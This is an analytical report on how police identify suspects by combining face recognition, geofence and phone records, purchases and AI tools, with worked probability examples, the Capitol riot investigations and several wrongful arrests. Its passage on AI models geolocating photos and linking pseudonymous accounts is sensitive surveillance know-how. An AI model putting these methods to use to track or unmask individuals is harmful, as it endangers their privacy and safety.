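### The law in late 2026

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. It usually requires the police to get a warrant before they search for evidence of a crime. The warrant must rest on probable cause and describe precisely what they may search. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the police had carried out a search when they obtained Chatrie's location data.

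The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count, and that Chatrie had given up his privacy by choosing to share his location with Google. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion rejected both arguments. She reasoned that even a short record can reveal a visit to a doctor or a political meeting, and that the amendment's protection does not depend on how much information the police obtain. She also reasoned that the choice to share was not very meaningful, because Google repeatedly prompted people to turn the service on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it.

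Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the case differed from *Carpenter* because the period was short, the location was public and Chatrie had opted in. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority's result but not its reasoning. He would have treated the location record as Chatrie's own property, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) explains.

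The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, and sent that question back to the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor would have ruled against the warrant at once, because no judge supervised the second and third steps. Their objection fits the numbers, since the circle accounted for nearly all the measurable narrowing, while the officers chose the nine users and then the three.

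Law professors and a former magistrate judge have urged the Fourth Circuit to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*. The court had not yet ruled by 20 October, when Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026) reported that it had scheduled a hearing.

A ruling against the warrant may not help Chatrie, who pleaded guilty before he appealed. Courts can admit evidence from a defective warrant if the police relied on it in good faith, and the trial judge did so in his case. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) expects the evidence to be admitted again, but says the decision matters for future searches. It also notes that nobody yet knows whether the police can write a valid geofence warrant.

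By July 2025 Google had deleted all the Location History on its servers or moved it to users' own phones, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber had also received geofence warrants, but a Fourth Circuit judge wrote in 2025 that Google was the only company known to respond. The police can still ask other app companies for location data. NC Criminal Law gives the example of Starbucks, whose app collects precise locations and whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long the company keeps them.

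Tower dumps remain available because phone companies need mast records to run their networks. In *Carpenter*, the Court expressly declined to decide whether tower dumps require a warrant. Kagan's reasoning that even a small amount of location data is protected makes it harder to argue that no warrant is needed, although a mast record reveals much less about each person than Location History did.

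The law on purchased data is even less settled. In Chatrie's case, the police compelled a company to produce records, whereas a broker sells them willingly. Kagan's opinion uses both "demand" and "acquire" to describe how police get location information. Buying data fits only the second word, so each side can find support in her wording. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate did not pass it. Montana adopted a similar restriction for its own agencies in 2025.

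## Combining face search with location and other records

Suppose the police have two lists of people who might be the shop robber. One comes from searching the blurred frame against 10 million licence photographs. The other comes from a company that still keeps phone location records, and contains the owners of phones that were near the shop. Nearly everyone on each list is innocent, but very few innocent people should be on both.

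### Joining two lists

A face search returns licence records with names, birth dates and addresses. A phone list starts as account or phone numbers, so the police have to find out whose they are before they can compare the lists. This comparison, which database engineers call a join, keeps only the people who appear on both lists.

Suppose the frame is so poor that one stranger in 200,000 matches it. The face search then returns about 50 innocent people. The phone list includes 400 of the 10 million people in the registry. If looking like the robber has nothing to do with being near the shop, each of the 50 has a 1 in 25,000 chance of being on the phone list. The expected number of innocent people on both lists is

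50 × 400/10,000,000 = 0.002.

The face match provides 17.6 bits of identifying information, and appearing on the phone list provides 14.6, for a total of 32.2. That is about nine bits more than the 23.3 needed to single out one person in a registry of this size.

The robber has to be on both lists too. Suppose there is a 70% chance that he carried a phone the company recorded and an 85% chance that he has a licence photograph, and that the search always finds him if he is on file. He is then on both lists with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. By Bayes' rule, if the join leaves exactly one person, the chance that it is the robber is

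0.595/(0.595 + 0.405 × λ),

where λ is the expected number of innocent people on both lists. The table compares independent lists with a case where people who resemble the robber are 100 times more likely than others to have been near the shop:

| | Independent lists | Related lists |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people expected on both (λ) | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| Join leaves only the robber | 59.4% | 48.7% |
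| Join leaves the robber and somebody innocent | 0.1% | 10.8% |
| Join leaves only innocent people | 0.1% | 7.3% |
| Join leaves nobody | 40.4% | 33.2% |
| Chance that a sole name is right | 99.9% | 88.0% |

If the lists are independent and only one name appears on all of them, that name is very likely the robber's. But the robber is missing from at least one list in about 40% of cases, and that would rise to 52% if the face search also missed 20% of people on file.

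In this example, the face search never misses anyone on file, so if combining the records leaves nobody, lowering the face-match threshold would only add innocent people to the list.

The police can also make mistakes when they match names between the lists. Fifty people on one list and 400 on the other make 20,000 pairs. If two random people have a one in a million chance of sharing a full name, about 0.02 pairs will match by coincidence on average, which is ten times the 0.002 people expected to really be on both lists. Birth dates would remove nearly all of these coincidences, but a phone account may not include one. The police can miss the right person if his phone is in his partner's name.

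### Filtering before or after the face search

The police can search all 10 million photographs and then check the matches against the phone list, or search only the photographs of the 400 people on that list. With the same match threshold, both methods leave the same people. At a false match rate of one in 200,000, searching 400 photographs gives an average of 0.002 innocent matches.

Whether the police search faces or check phones first matters if they ask for a fixed number of candidates. If they start by searching 10 million faces, the robber might rank 60th, and a list of 50 would leave him out before anyone checked the phones. If they first use the phones to narrow the search to 400 people, he only has to outrank the other 399. NIST's formula for how misses increase with gallery size suggests that the smaller search would fail to rank him first a little over half as often as the larger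 one, although NIST fitted the formula to much larger galleries.

But without a threshold, the top name in a search of 400 people can be right at most 59.5% of the time, which is the chance that the robber is among them. A wrong name would belong to someone who really was near the shop, so the mistake would look convincing. If the police instead searched the whole registry for 50 candidates and then checked them against the phone list, they would usually be left with nobody when the robber was missing from that list.

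A small gallery also makes a looser threshold practical. At a false match rate of one in 4,000, a search of the whole registry would return an average of 2,500 innocent people, while a search of the 400 would return 0.1. Suppose the looser threshold cut misses among people on file from 20% to 5%. The police would then find the robber in 57% of cases instead of 48%, but when a search returned only one name, that name would be right 93% of the time instead of 99.8%. The looser threshold seems worth using if the name is only a lead that police will check, but not if it is the main evidence.

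If the robber left his phone at home, searching only the 400 means the police will never see that his licence photograph was the best match in the state. It is safer to search the whole registry and use the phone list to decide whom to check first. A candidate's presence on the phone list has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.00004 = 17,500, or 14.1 bits in favour. His absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.3, or 1.7 bits against, which is too weak to rule him out.

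### Why innocent people end up on both lists

The figure of 0.002 depends on resemblance and presence being independent, but several things can connect them.

A face search's false matches usually resemble the robber in sex, age and ethnic origin, and the crowd near the shop may too. Suppose men aged 20 to 40 make up 15% of the registry, and all 50 false matches are men of that age. If everybody on the phone list is also a man of that age, perhaps because the shop is next to a football ground, the expected number of innocent people on both lists rises from 0.002 to 0.013. If the crowd and the false matches also all belong to an ethnic group that makes up a tenth of the registry's men of that age, the expected number rises to 0.13. No real crowd is quite that uniform, so 0.13 is close to the worst case for strangers.

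A relative can add as much risk as the whole crowd. If the robber's brother has a one in three chance of matching the poor frame and a one in five chance of having been near the shop, he adds 0.07. Adding the crowd's share gives the 0.2 in the table.

A man who lives above the shop will probably be on the phone list whether or not he is the robber, so his phone record provides about 0 bits of evidence instead of 14. If he happens to look like the robber, the join will return him even though his face is the only real evidence against him.

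Other databases overlap in the same way. If a fifth of the people in the registry live within reach of the shop, a nearby address provides 2.3 bits of information by itself. But most people on the phone list live nearby, so an address adds very little once the police have used that list.

### Narrowing the Capitol phone list

The largest documented investigation to combine face searches with phone records followed the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when a crowd broke in while Congress was certifying the presidential election. Prosecutors had charged about 1,583 people by January 2025 (Justice Department, 2025). Phone records were unusually strong evidence because the building was closed to the public, so just being inside was an offence for most of the crowd. Records placing a phone in a shop would be weaker evidence, since the phone could belong to any customer.

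A week after the attack, a judge approved a geofence warrant for Google accounts recorded in the building between 2:00 and 6:30 p.m. In the Justice Department's *United States' Supplement to Its Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Suppress* (2023), prosecutors described how they shortened the list before they asked for names:

| Step | Accounts left |
|---|---|
| Recorded inside the building during the riot | 5,723 |
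| Not recorded there around noon or 9 p.m. | 5,508 |
| At least one reading with its whole margin of error inside the building | 1,498 |
| After restoring 37 accounts that seemed to have deleted data | 1,535 |

The noon and evening checks removed people who were probably in the building lawfully, such as staff. (A judge in another defendant's case gave the second figure as 5,518.) In May 2021 a second warrant covered the Capitol grounds and produced 12,370 accounts. Prosecutors applied similar tests and got the names behind another 7,806 accounts, bringing the total to 9,341.

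The margin-of-error test removed 73% of the accounts that had passed the earlier check. It probably excluded many people who had been inside, but it was justified because agents had found location readings in places that nobody could have reached or that surveillance video showed were empty at the time.

Restoring the 37 accounts is harder to justify. They had failed the margin-of-error test, but their location data had disappeared within a week of the riot, and prosecutors treated the suspected deletion as a further sign of guilt. Someone who had stood outside the building might also have deleted their data, for fear of being wrongly placed inside it.

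The noon and evening checks also roughly indicate how many people a phone list misses. Prosecutors assumed for illustration that 1,500 people were lawfully in the building at those times, but Google had records for only 215 accounts, or about 14%. Many people didn't use Google's location service, and prosecutors pointed out that phones record fewer positions when people sit still. iPhones also recorded fewer positions than Android phones. Rioters moved around and took photographs, so the list probably included a larger share of them, but absence from it was still weak evidence that someone had stayed out.

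### How investigators identified people at the Capitol

In most of the early cases, the first lead came from a person rather than a database. Mark Harris, in *How Tech Automated the January 6 Investigations*, an analysis of court filings for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, found a sharp change in 2023:

| | Cases until the end of 2022 | Cases in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Witness first named the suspect | 63% | 13% |
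| Location data first identified the suspect | about 4% | about 20% |
| Filing cited face recognition | under 5% | over a third |

Much of this change is probably due to the order in which the FBI solved the cases. Many rioters had posted about what they did, and their friends and relatives reported them. The people who remained had been more careful or less well known. In 25 cases, image recognition provided the first evidence. By early 2024, prosecutors had used the first geofence list, which contained 1,535 accounts, to charge fewer than 200 people.

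Other counts seem to disagree because they measure different things. Reyes (2023), in *How OSINT powered the largest criminal investigation in US history*, reviewed charging documents for 940 defendants and found that 87.9% of the cases rested at least partly on publicly available material, such as social media posts, press videos and public records. The category for tips held only 3% of cases, but it excluded every case in which investigators had also used public material.

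Of 146 guilty pleas reviewed in S.T.O.P.'s *January 6th*, 104 involved public tips and three involved face recognition. S.T.O.P., an American group that campaigns against surveillance, concludes that police do not need surveillance technology to identify suspects. That is a fair reading of those cases, but people who plead guilty early may have been the easiest to identify, and Harris's later figures are evidence against the group's conclusion. Harris also found that investigators' filings were often vague about how they had matched faces to names, so all of these counts may understate the use of face recognition.

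Investigators used the evidence in different orders in different cases, and the order affects how much each item adds. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* describes the investigation of David Rhine, which began with two tips within a week of the riot. In March 2021 one of the tipsters gave agents text messages in which Rhine described what he had seen. Records from Google and a phone company placed his phone at the Capitol. Agents failed to find him in surveillance video in June but found him in a second review in July. The same tipster recognised him in one picture but not in others. The FBI therefore used both the phone records and the video to test a name it already had.

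The location records could also be imprecise. Google's readings put Rhine's phone inside the geofence from 2:24 to 4:37 p.m., but prosecutors said he entered the building at 2:42 and left at 3:04. The later readings could mean that he stayed nearby, but the readings alone could not have shown when he went in or out.

In the case of Joshua Coker, of Ohio, investigators used phone data before face recognition. According to the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, agents searched the Capitol phone data in December 2021 for numbers with Toledo area codes. The blog emptywheel reports that the FBI also shared phone identifiers with regional intelligence centres to look for local participants. One of the Toledo numbers led agents to Coker's name, which led them to his licence photograph. Someone cooperating with the FBI who had access to face recognition then used that photograph to search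 publicly available images of the riot.

This reverses the usual search, because the licence photograph is the probe and the crowd is the gallery. If the images showed 10,000 different people, a false match rate of one in 200,000 would produce an average of 0.05 false matches, compared with 50 in a registry of 10 million. Coker's face was also not used to put him on the phone list, so the match added evidence. However, the crowd was still more likely than a random sample to include men who looked like him.

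The charging document cites more evidence against Coker than location data and image recognition, although Harris wrote that the FBI used only these to identify him and gather information about his actions. Call records were consistent with a trip from Toledo to Washington and back, and Coker had missed work from 5 to 12 January. A co-worker recognised him in a picture, and he wrote in a message on the day of the riot that he had "just stormed" the building. The phone account was in his apparent partner's name, so a search that matched records only by the phone company's subscriber names would have missed him.

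In other cases, investigators used face recognition first. The Washington Times (2021) reported that FBI agents used it to identify a Kentucky man, then went undercover to try to get him to incriminate himself. When face recognition comes first, the case depends more on the evidence gathered afterward.

Harris describes a weaker case, in which investigators had video of a man with a stick but didn't know his name. In January 2023 police in Massachusetts stopped a driver for a broken headlight, and the FBI later matched his face to the video. The charging document contained no other evidence that he had been at the Capitol.

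Reyes argues that the amount of digital evidence made the Capitol cases more reliable, because sources could confirm one another. In his example, a woman appeared in a newspaper's video, another rioter's video and surveillance footage, and investigators also used phone data and flight records as evidence that she was there. This is persuasive, but there are fewer independent sources than it seems. If the three videos follow one person, a mistake about who she is affects all three. The phone and flight records do not depend on her face, but a flight to Washington does not distinguish people who entered the Capitol from people who only attended the rally.

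### A lookalike in the same crowd

In April 2021 FBI agents searched the Alaska home of Marilyn Hueper, whom they took for a woman suspected of helping to steal a laptop from House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's office. HuffPost reported that an agent had compared Hueper's licence photograph with pictures of the suspect and written that they showed the same person. A witness who knew Hueper agreed. Hueper had been on the Capitol grounds on the day of the theft, was about the same age as the suspect, and had similar hair and a similar black jacket.

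The Homer woman had been misidentified. KTOO's *Someone else, not a Homer woman, is said to be Capitol intruder* (2021) reported that prosecutors later charged a woman from New York State, who allegedly admitted to entering Pelosi's office.

Two of the three pieces of evidence against Hueper, the agent's judgment and the witness's, were based on the same resemblance. The third was that she had been in Washington, which was also true of everyone else in the crowd. The crowd had gathered for a political rally, so it probably contained more people of her age and background than a random crowd of the same size.

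HuffPost suggested that a face recognition check would almost certainly have ruled Hueper out, and that checking her phone against the government's list might have too. The face check would have been worth doing, but the phone check would have been weaker. Google had such records for only about a third of its users, so her absence from the list would have cut the odds that she was the suspect by only about a third. Her absence would have been even weaker evidence if, as she said, her phone could not connect to the internet because the network was overloaded. A record showing her phone somewhere else while the suspect was in Pelosi's office would have been much better evidence.

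### Number plates, purchases and social media

Police can also use a join when they have no usable picture of a face. On the evening before the Capitol attack, somebody placed pipe bombs, which did not explode, near the headquarters of the Republican and Democratic parties. The FBI had video of the person walking nearby but made no arrest until December 2025, when it charged Brian Cole, a Virginia man. Prosecutors say he confessed, according to the Associated Press' *Judge sets February trial for man charged with planting pipe bombs* (2026). His trial is due to start in February 2027.

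*Four Years and 345 Days* (2025), a post on the blog emptywheel, quotes a Wall Street Journal account of the investigation. T-Mobile phone records had sat unused for four years because agents could not read them, until an officer wrote a program that could. People familiar with the case told the newspaper that reading the records led to Cole's number, because the phone's movements matched the video. The charging document lists seven connections between 7:39 and 8:24 p.m., through five sectors of the company's masts. The phone made one of these connections at 7:39:27, and five seconds later a camera filmed the person in a place that the sectors could cover.

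Emptywheel notes that investigators described the positions only as "consistent with" the coverage areas, without the usual estimate of how likely the phone was to be within a certain distance. The defence could also challenge whether the new program read the data correctly.

Number-plate readers are cameras that record the plate, time and place of each passing car. Police can then look up the registered owner, although somebody else may have been driving. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that one recorded Cole's car about half a mile from the scene at about 7:10 p.m. People usually travel with their phones, so if Cole's phone was in the area that evening, his car was likely to be nearby whether or not he placed the bombs. The camera record therefore adds little to the phone record, though it does help show that Cole, and not somebody else, had the phone.

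Purchases are more independent of location. Investigators examined 233,000 purchases of the type of pipe cap used in the bombs, according to Michigan Public's *Pipe bomb suspect said he believed 2020 election was stolen* (2025). If each had a different buyer, knowing that someone was among them would provide about 10.5 bits of information relative to the US population, far too little to single anyone out. In a phone list of 5,000 people, about three would have bought such a cap by chance.

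The FBI said that Cole had also bought wire, steel wool and battery connectors. People who repair their own homes buy many of these things together, so each additional item narrows the search less than the one before. A bomb-maker who pays cash doesn't appear on the list of buyers.

Social media differs from these records because people often attach their own names to it. Harris found that investigators cited social networks in about two-thirds of the Capitol cases up to the end of 2022, but used Facebook to identify only three of more than 200 new suspects in 2023. Reyes notes that some defendants had deleted their posts and profiles after the riot. Social media is therefore more useful for identifying people who talk about what they did, and becomes less useful once people know that the police are looking.

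### AI models that find places and link accounts

AI models that process both images and text can now use details such as buildings, plants and signs to estimate where a photograph was taken, even without location data attached. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, tested 25 models on four sets of images. The models reached 61% accuracy on images resembling social media posts but did poorly on ordinary street views. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a smaller test in which OpenAI's o3 model located 50 personal selfies much more accurately than untrained people.

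In *AI Knows Where You Are*, Wang, Shao and Kim (2025) tested how accurately models could locate street views from South Korea, alone and with two kinds of caption. Captions with revealing details raised accuracy substantially, and the type of input affected accuracy more than the model's size or design did. The models also tended to guess major cities.

Models have improved a lot since these tests, so their accuracy is probably higher now. But if accuracy were still 61%, an investigator who used the estimate as a strict filter would discard the right place about four times in ten. The bias towards cities would make those mistakes worse, because a search area drawn around a wrong guess in a city centre would include many more innocent people than one drawn around a village.

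Language models can also link records that have no name or number in common. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes experiments in which the models connected pseudonymous accounts to each other or to real identities better than older methods did. Those methods often needed data organised into fields, such as ratings or dates, but language models can work from ordinary posts. The researchers conclude that each extra detail a person posts makes a link more likely. They doubt that AI companies can block this use, because each of the tasks involved looks harmless on its own.

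The same arithmetic applies to writing as to a face. In *Pseudpocalypse*, the blogger dynomight calculates that singling out one writer among the 490 million people in the English-speaking world takes about 29 bits of information. By dynomight's rough estimate, writing contains clues to 106 bits about its author: 17 from traits such as age and occupation, 39 from personality and 50 from style. These figures are guesses, though they are already reduced to account for traits that tend to occur together. A reader would have to judge every trait perfectly to learn this much, so a short post would reveal far less.

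For the shop robbery, a linked account is useful only if something connects the man in the frame to one of the accounts, such as a post about the robbery or a picture of the same jacket. The police would also have to check whether their leads were independent. If a model places a photograph near the shop because of its caption and links the account to a local man because of the same caption, the two results count as one piece of evidence.

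## Human review, wrongful arrests and the results of police searches

After a face search, a reviewer has to decide whether any of the candidates is the person being sought. If that person is not in the gallery, the reviewer has to reject every candidate. Most people are poor at this, including many who do it professionally.

### What a reviewer does

Some choices that affect the result come before the search. In the affidavit that NACDL published, Clare Garvie describes how an investigator chooses a frame and a database, and sometimes edits the frame. If the investigator fills in part of the face from another person's photograph, the program computes a template from both people and cannot separate the suspect's features from the other person's.

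The program returns a list of candidates, which in New York in 2019 held 200 or more faces. A reviewer compares the photo of the unknown person with the candidates by eye and may conclude that none of them is the right person. The FBI's unit forwards at most two candidates, and Utah requires two employees to agree. Elsewhere, the detective on the case may run the search and choose the match alone.

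### How well people match strangers' faces

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, used Australian passport photographs to test how well people can find a person among a program's closest matches. They searched a database of more than a million photographs with a Cognitec program and showed participants each applicant's picture with the eight most similar faces. In half of the trials, they replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the applicant or say that he or she was not there.

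| Group | People tested | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review such lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the passport staff. The staff did better than a random choice among the nine possible answers, which would be right only 11% of the time, but they often picked the wrong person or overlooked the right one. The time limit was probably not the main cause of these errors, because 36 students with no limit got only 45% of lists right for adult applicants and 39% for children.

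Practice did not seem to make the passport staff more accurate. They checked about 60 lists a day, but those with more years in the job did no better. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) had already reported that experience made no difference when officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. Those officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. One likely reason practice doesn't help is that reviewers rarely find out when they are wrong.

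The specialist examiners missed the right person about as often as everyone else, but they picked a wrong person less often, which is more useful for preventing wrongful arrests. Natural ability matters too. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven "super-recognisers", people who are unusually good with faces, scored 76% on the same kind of test, compared with 46% for students. A police force could improve its reviews by testing staff and giving the work to those who score highest.

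White and colleagues think the software made the task harder by picking the most confusing wrong faces from a huge database. Better software may not solve this problem. *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images* cites work suggesting that newer programs return more plausible wrong faces.

Examiners do much better with more time. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, gave five groups of people 20 difficult pairs of photographs, 12 showing the same person and eight showing different people. Everyone except the students had three months and could use image software. They rated each pair from +3 (strong support for the same person) to −3 (strong support for different people). The researchers scored each participant by the chance that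 a same-person pair would get a higher rating than a different-person pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Group or program | Score (median for people) |
|---|---|
| 57 facial examiners | 0.93 |
| 30 facial reviewers, who do faster and less rigorous comparisons | 0.87 |
| 13 super-recognisers | 0.83 |
| 53 fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| 31 students | 0.68 |
| Program from 2015 | 0.68 |
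| Program from 2016 | 0.76 |
| Two programs from 2017 | 0.85 and 0.96 |

The facial examiners gave a pair of different people the highest rating in only 0.9% of judgements, or about four out of 456. This is encouraging for courts, where a confident mistake does the most damage. But the photographs were clear and nearly frontal, unlike the shop frame, and every specialist group included at least one person who scored below the median student.

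Averaging one examiner's ratings with those of the best program gave a median score of 1, better than averaging two examiners' ratings. This suggests that people and programs make different mistakes. But the police cannot get the full benefit by adding an examiner to a search, because the examiner sees only faces to which the program already gave high scores.

### How scores and case details sway a reviewer

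Many programs show a score beside each candidate, and some also show a criminal record. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested how such details affect people's judgement. They showed 149 American volunteers real surveillance images of suspects, each with three candidates. The candidates were presumably all innocent, since the researchers had found them with an ordinary image search.

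In one task, the researchers randomly gave the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. Volunteers rated how much each candidate resembled the suspect on a seven-point scale, giving the one with the highest score an average of 4.2 and the others 3.6 and 3.2. But the scores did not affect whom they picked, and they chose the candidate with each score about a third of the time.

In the other task, the researchers randomly chose which candidate to describe as having convictions for similar crimes, which as having been in prison when the crime happened, and which as a Coast Guard veteran. Of the 84 volunteers who picked someone, 51% picked the man with the convictions. Another 26% picked the man who had supposedly been in prison, so many of them were probably not reading carefully.

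The candidates were white in the first task and Black in the second, so the experiment cannot show whether a criminal record has more influence than a score. The volunteers also had no training, but many official users have none either. Stewart and Kukucka cite a federal audit that found only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed training in it.

A suspect's record of similar robberies can be evidence about who robbed the shop, but it is not evidence about whether two photographs show the same face. If knowing about the record makes the reviewer see a stronger resemblance, a detective who cites both the resemblance and the record is counting the record twice.

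A candidate's position on the list can also mislead professionals. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers shuffled the results of fingerprint searches. Examiners spent more time on whichever print appeared at the top and more often declared it a match.

Researchers disagree about what reviewers should see. Stewart and Kukucka suggest shuffling the candidates and hiding scores and records, at least until the reviewer has recorded a decision. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users* recommends always showing the score. In its experiment, a program helped people decide whether two photographs matched. People quickly became more willing to accept a match when the program gave only a verdict. The shift was smaller and slower when it gave a score.

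Both recommendations can be right because the tasks differ. When a reviewer checks one pair, the score gives new information about that pair. In a search, the program selects every candidate for its high score, so the reviewer loses less information if the scores are hidden at first.

Human review does not always improve accuracy. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes earlier experiments in which people using a program did worse than the program alone, because they overruled correct answers and failed to catch mistakes. Other research found that people rely more on a program when masks cover the faces (*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*) and when they have less time (*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*). Both conditions apply to a detective who has a heavy caseload and an image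 of a partly hidden face.

Screen layout also matters, though perhaps not in the way eyewitness research suggests. Stewart and Kukucka recommend showing candidates one at a time, so that reviewers don't just pick the best of the group. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, tested this with 180 untrained people and a copy of the Italian police system, which always returns 50 candidates. When the right person was missing, participants made fewer false identifications with eight faces on screen than with four or one. Participants first had to memorise the suspect's face, which police reviewers don't have to do, so I would want a replication before changing police software.

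### Why a line-up adds little after a face search

Police often check a candidate by showing a witness a line-up that includes his photograph. The witness's choice is much weaker evidence after a face search than after a tip, because the search returns someone who looks like the offender, and the other people in the line-up may not look like him.

The table compares line-ups with checks that use other information. The phone figures come from the earlier example of joining a face search with a phone list, and the others are invented:

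| Evidence | Chance if he is the robber | Chance if he is innocent | Bits in favour of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness picks him after a tip | 60% | 5% | 3.6 |
| Witness picks him after a face search | 60% | 40% | 0.6 |
| His phone was near the shop | 70% | 0.004% | 14.1 |
| Somebody used his bank card in person in another state at the time | 0.1% | 20% | −7.6 |

An untrained officer who compares the two photographs also adds little evidence. Naser and colleagues cite two experiments in which people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. In the first, people accepted 81% of the pairs that did and 22% of the pairs that did not. In the second, they accepted 85% and 15%. A judgment that the photographs matched provided about 1.9 bits of evidence in the first experiment and 2.5 in the second, and it would probably provide less against the lookalikes that a search of millions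 can find.

In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a face search and a line-up. In a brief in her lawsuit, the ACLU (2024), an American civil-liberties group, argued that a witness identification based solely on a face search is "inherently suggestive". That seems right when the witness saw roughly what the camera recorded. A witness who stood close to the robber may know his height, his voice or a tattoo that the image does not show, and a match on those details is stronger evidence.

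But witnesses sometimes identify someone who does not fit the description they gave. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a face search and after the victim picked his photograph from a line-up. He was about eight inches taller than the man she had described, and phone records placed him about 12 miles from the crime.

A fairer line-up would use fillers who resemble the robber as closely as the suspect does. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding known innocent lookalikes to candidate lists, such as people who had died before the crime. The same method could work in line-ups. If witnesses often picked these lookalikes, the police would know that a witness's choice was weak evidence.

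### How four wrongful arrests happened

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home in front of his wife and daughters, as *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence* describes. They held him overnight, then showed him two pictures from a boutique's security camera. Williams replied, "No, this is not me," according to Jones (2026) in *The Face of Criminality*.

State police matched a poor image of a man stealing watches to an old licence photograph of Williams, and warned that the result was only a lead. Detroit police then showed a line-up to a security contractor who had watched the video but had never seen the thief in person. When she picked Williams, she was repeating the program's comparison using the same footage. Prosecutors dropped the charge. Detroit's police chief at the time blamed sloppy detective work rather than the technology.

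In Angela Lipps's case, the weak point was the probe, the photograph used for the search. A woman had used a fake identity card in thefts from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. According to Lipps's lawsuit, an investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the card's photograph through a face recognition program, which returned a picture of Lipps from social media. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports her claim that the woman in the banks' surveillance video had a different build, features and tattoos from hers.

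Even a correct match to a fake card shows only whose picture is on it. The police still had to establish that the same person was in the bank, and the surveillance video was the obvious place to check. The lawsuit alleges that the Fargo detective who sought the arrest warrant did not investigate properly, but it does not accuse him of running the search.

Police arrested Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025, and she remained in jail until Christmas Eve. She acknowledges in her complaint that part of this detention was related to alleged probation violations in an unrelated Tennessee case. Prosecutors dropped the charges over the bank thefts after her lawyer produced bank records showing she was in Tennessee when they occurred. The police could have looked for such records before the arrest.

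Fargo's police at first denied doing anything wrong. Ratanpal (2026) reported in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* that the police chief admitted in March 2026 that the investigation included errors. He apologised to the community but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. The city declined to comment on the lawsuit, and her lawyer says it has never formally cleared her.

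In Jacksonville Beach, Florida, police suspected Richard Dillon of attempting to entice a child out of a McDonald's. Dillon's alibi was that he had been over 300 miles from the restaurant, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. The police relied on the face match despite his alibi, but he was innocent. Waagmeester (2026), in *Florida law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect*, reports that the arrest came eight months after the match, so the police had time to check.

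The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that a search of number-plate records indicated that Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county around that time, and that the detective left this out of his warrant application. The suspect was supposedly a regular customer, which would be very unlikely for somebody living in Fort Myers. The complaint also says that the probe image was poor and that Dillon's distinctive features differed from the suspect's.

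If these allegations are correct, the failure was in the information given to the judge. The number-plate search was only moderate evidence in Dillon's favour, since he could have travelled in another car. But together with his home address and the claim about a regular customer, it made the face match look much more like a coincidence. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, attributes several arrests in Jacksonville to police treating face recognition candidates as probable cause.

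A detective allegedly chose Alain Vizcay Osorio from two face recognition candidates without a good reason. On 30 August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. According to *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026), a newsletter post about the lawsuit, detective Ryan Kilmer ran a picture from the bank's camera through a face recognition program. The program returned an old booking photograph of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and another man's Facebook profile. The lawsuit does not explain why Kilmer chose Osorio, and alleges that Osorio looked very different from the man at the bank.

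At most one of the two could be the man in the bank, and the police did not know that either was. Choosing between them without further evidence therefore had less than a 50% chance of being right. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

### What is known about results overall

Wrongful arrests show how face searches can fail, but few police forces publish enough data to work out how often they do. The New York Police Department reported 9,850 requests for face searches in 2019, which produced 2,510 possible matches, including matches in 68 murders and 66 rapes. About a quarter of requests therefore produced a possible match, compared with 6.4% of searches in Utah.

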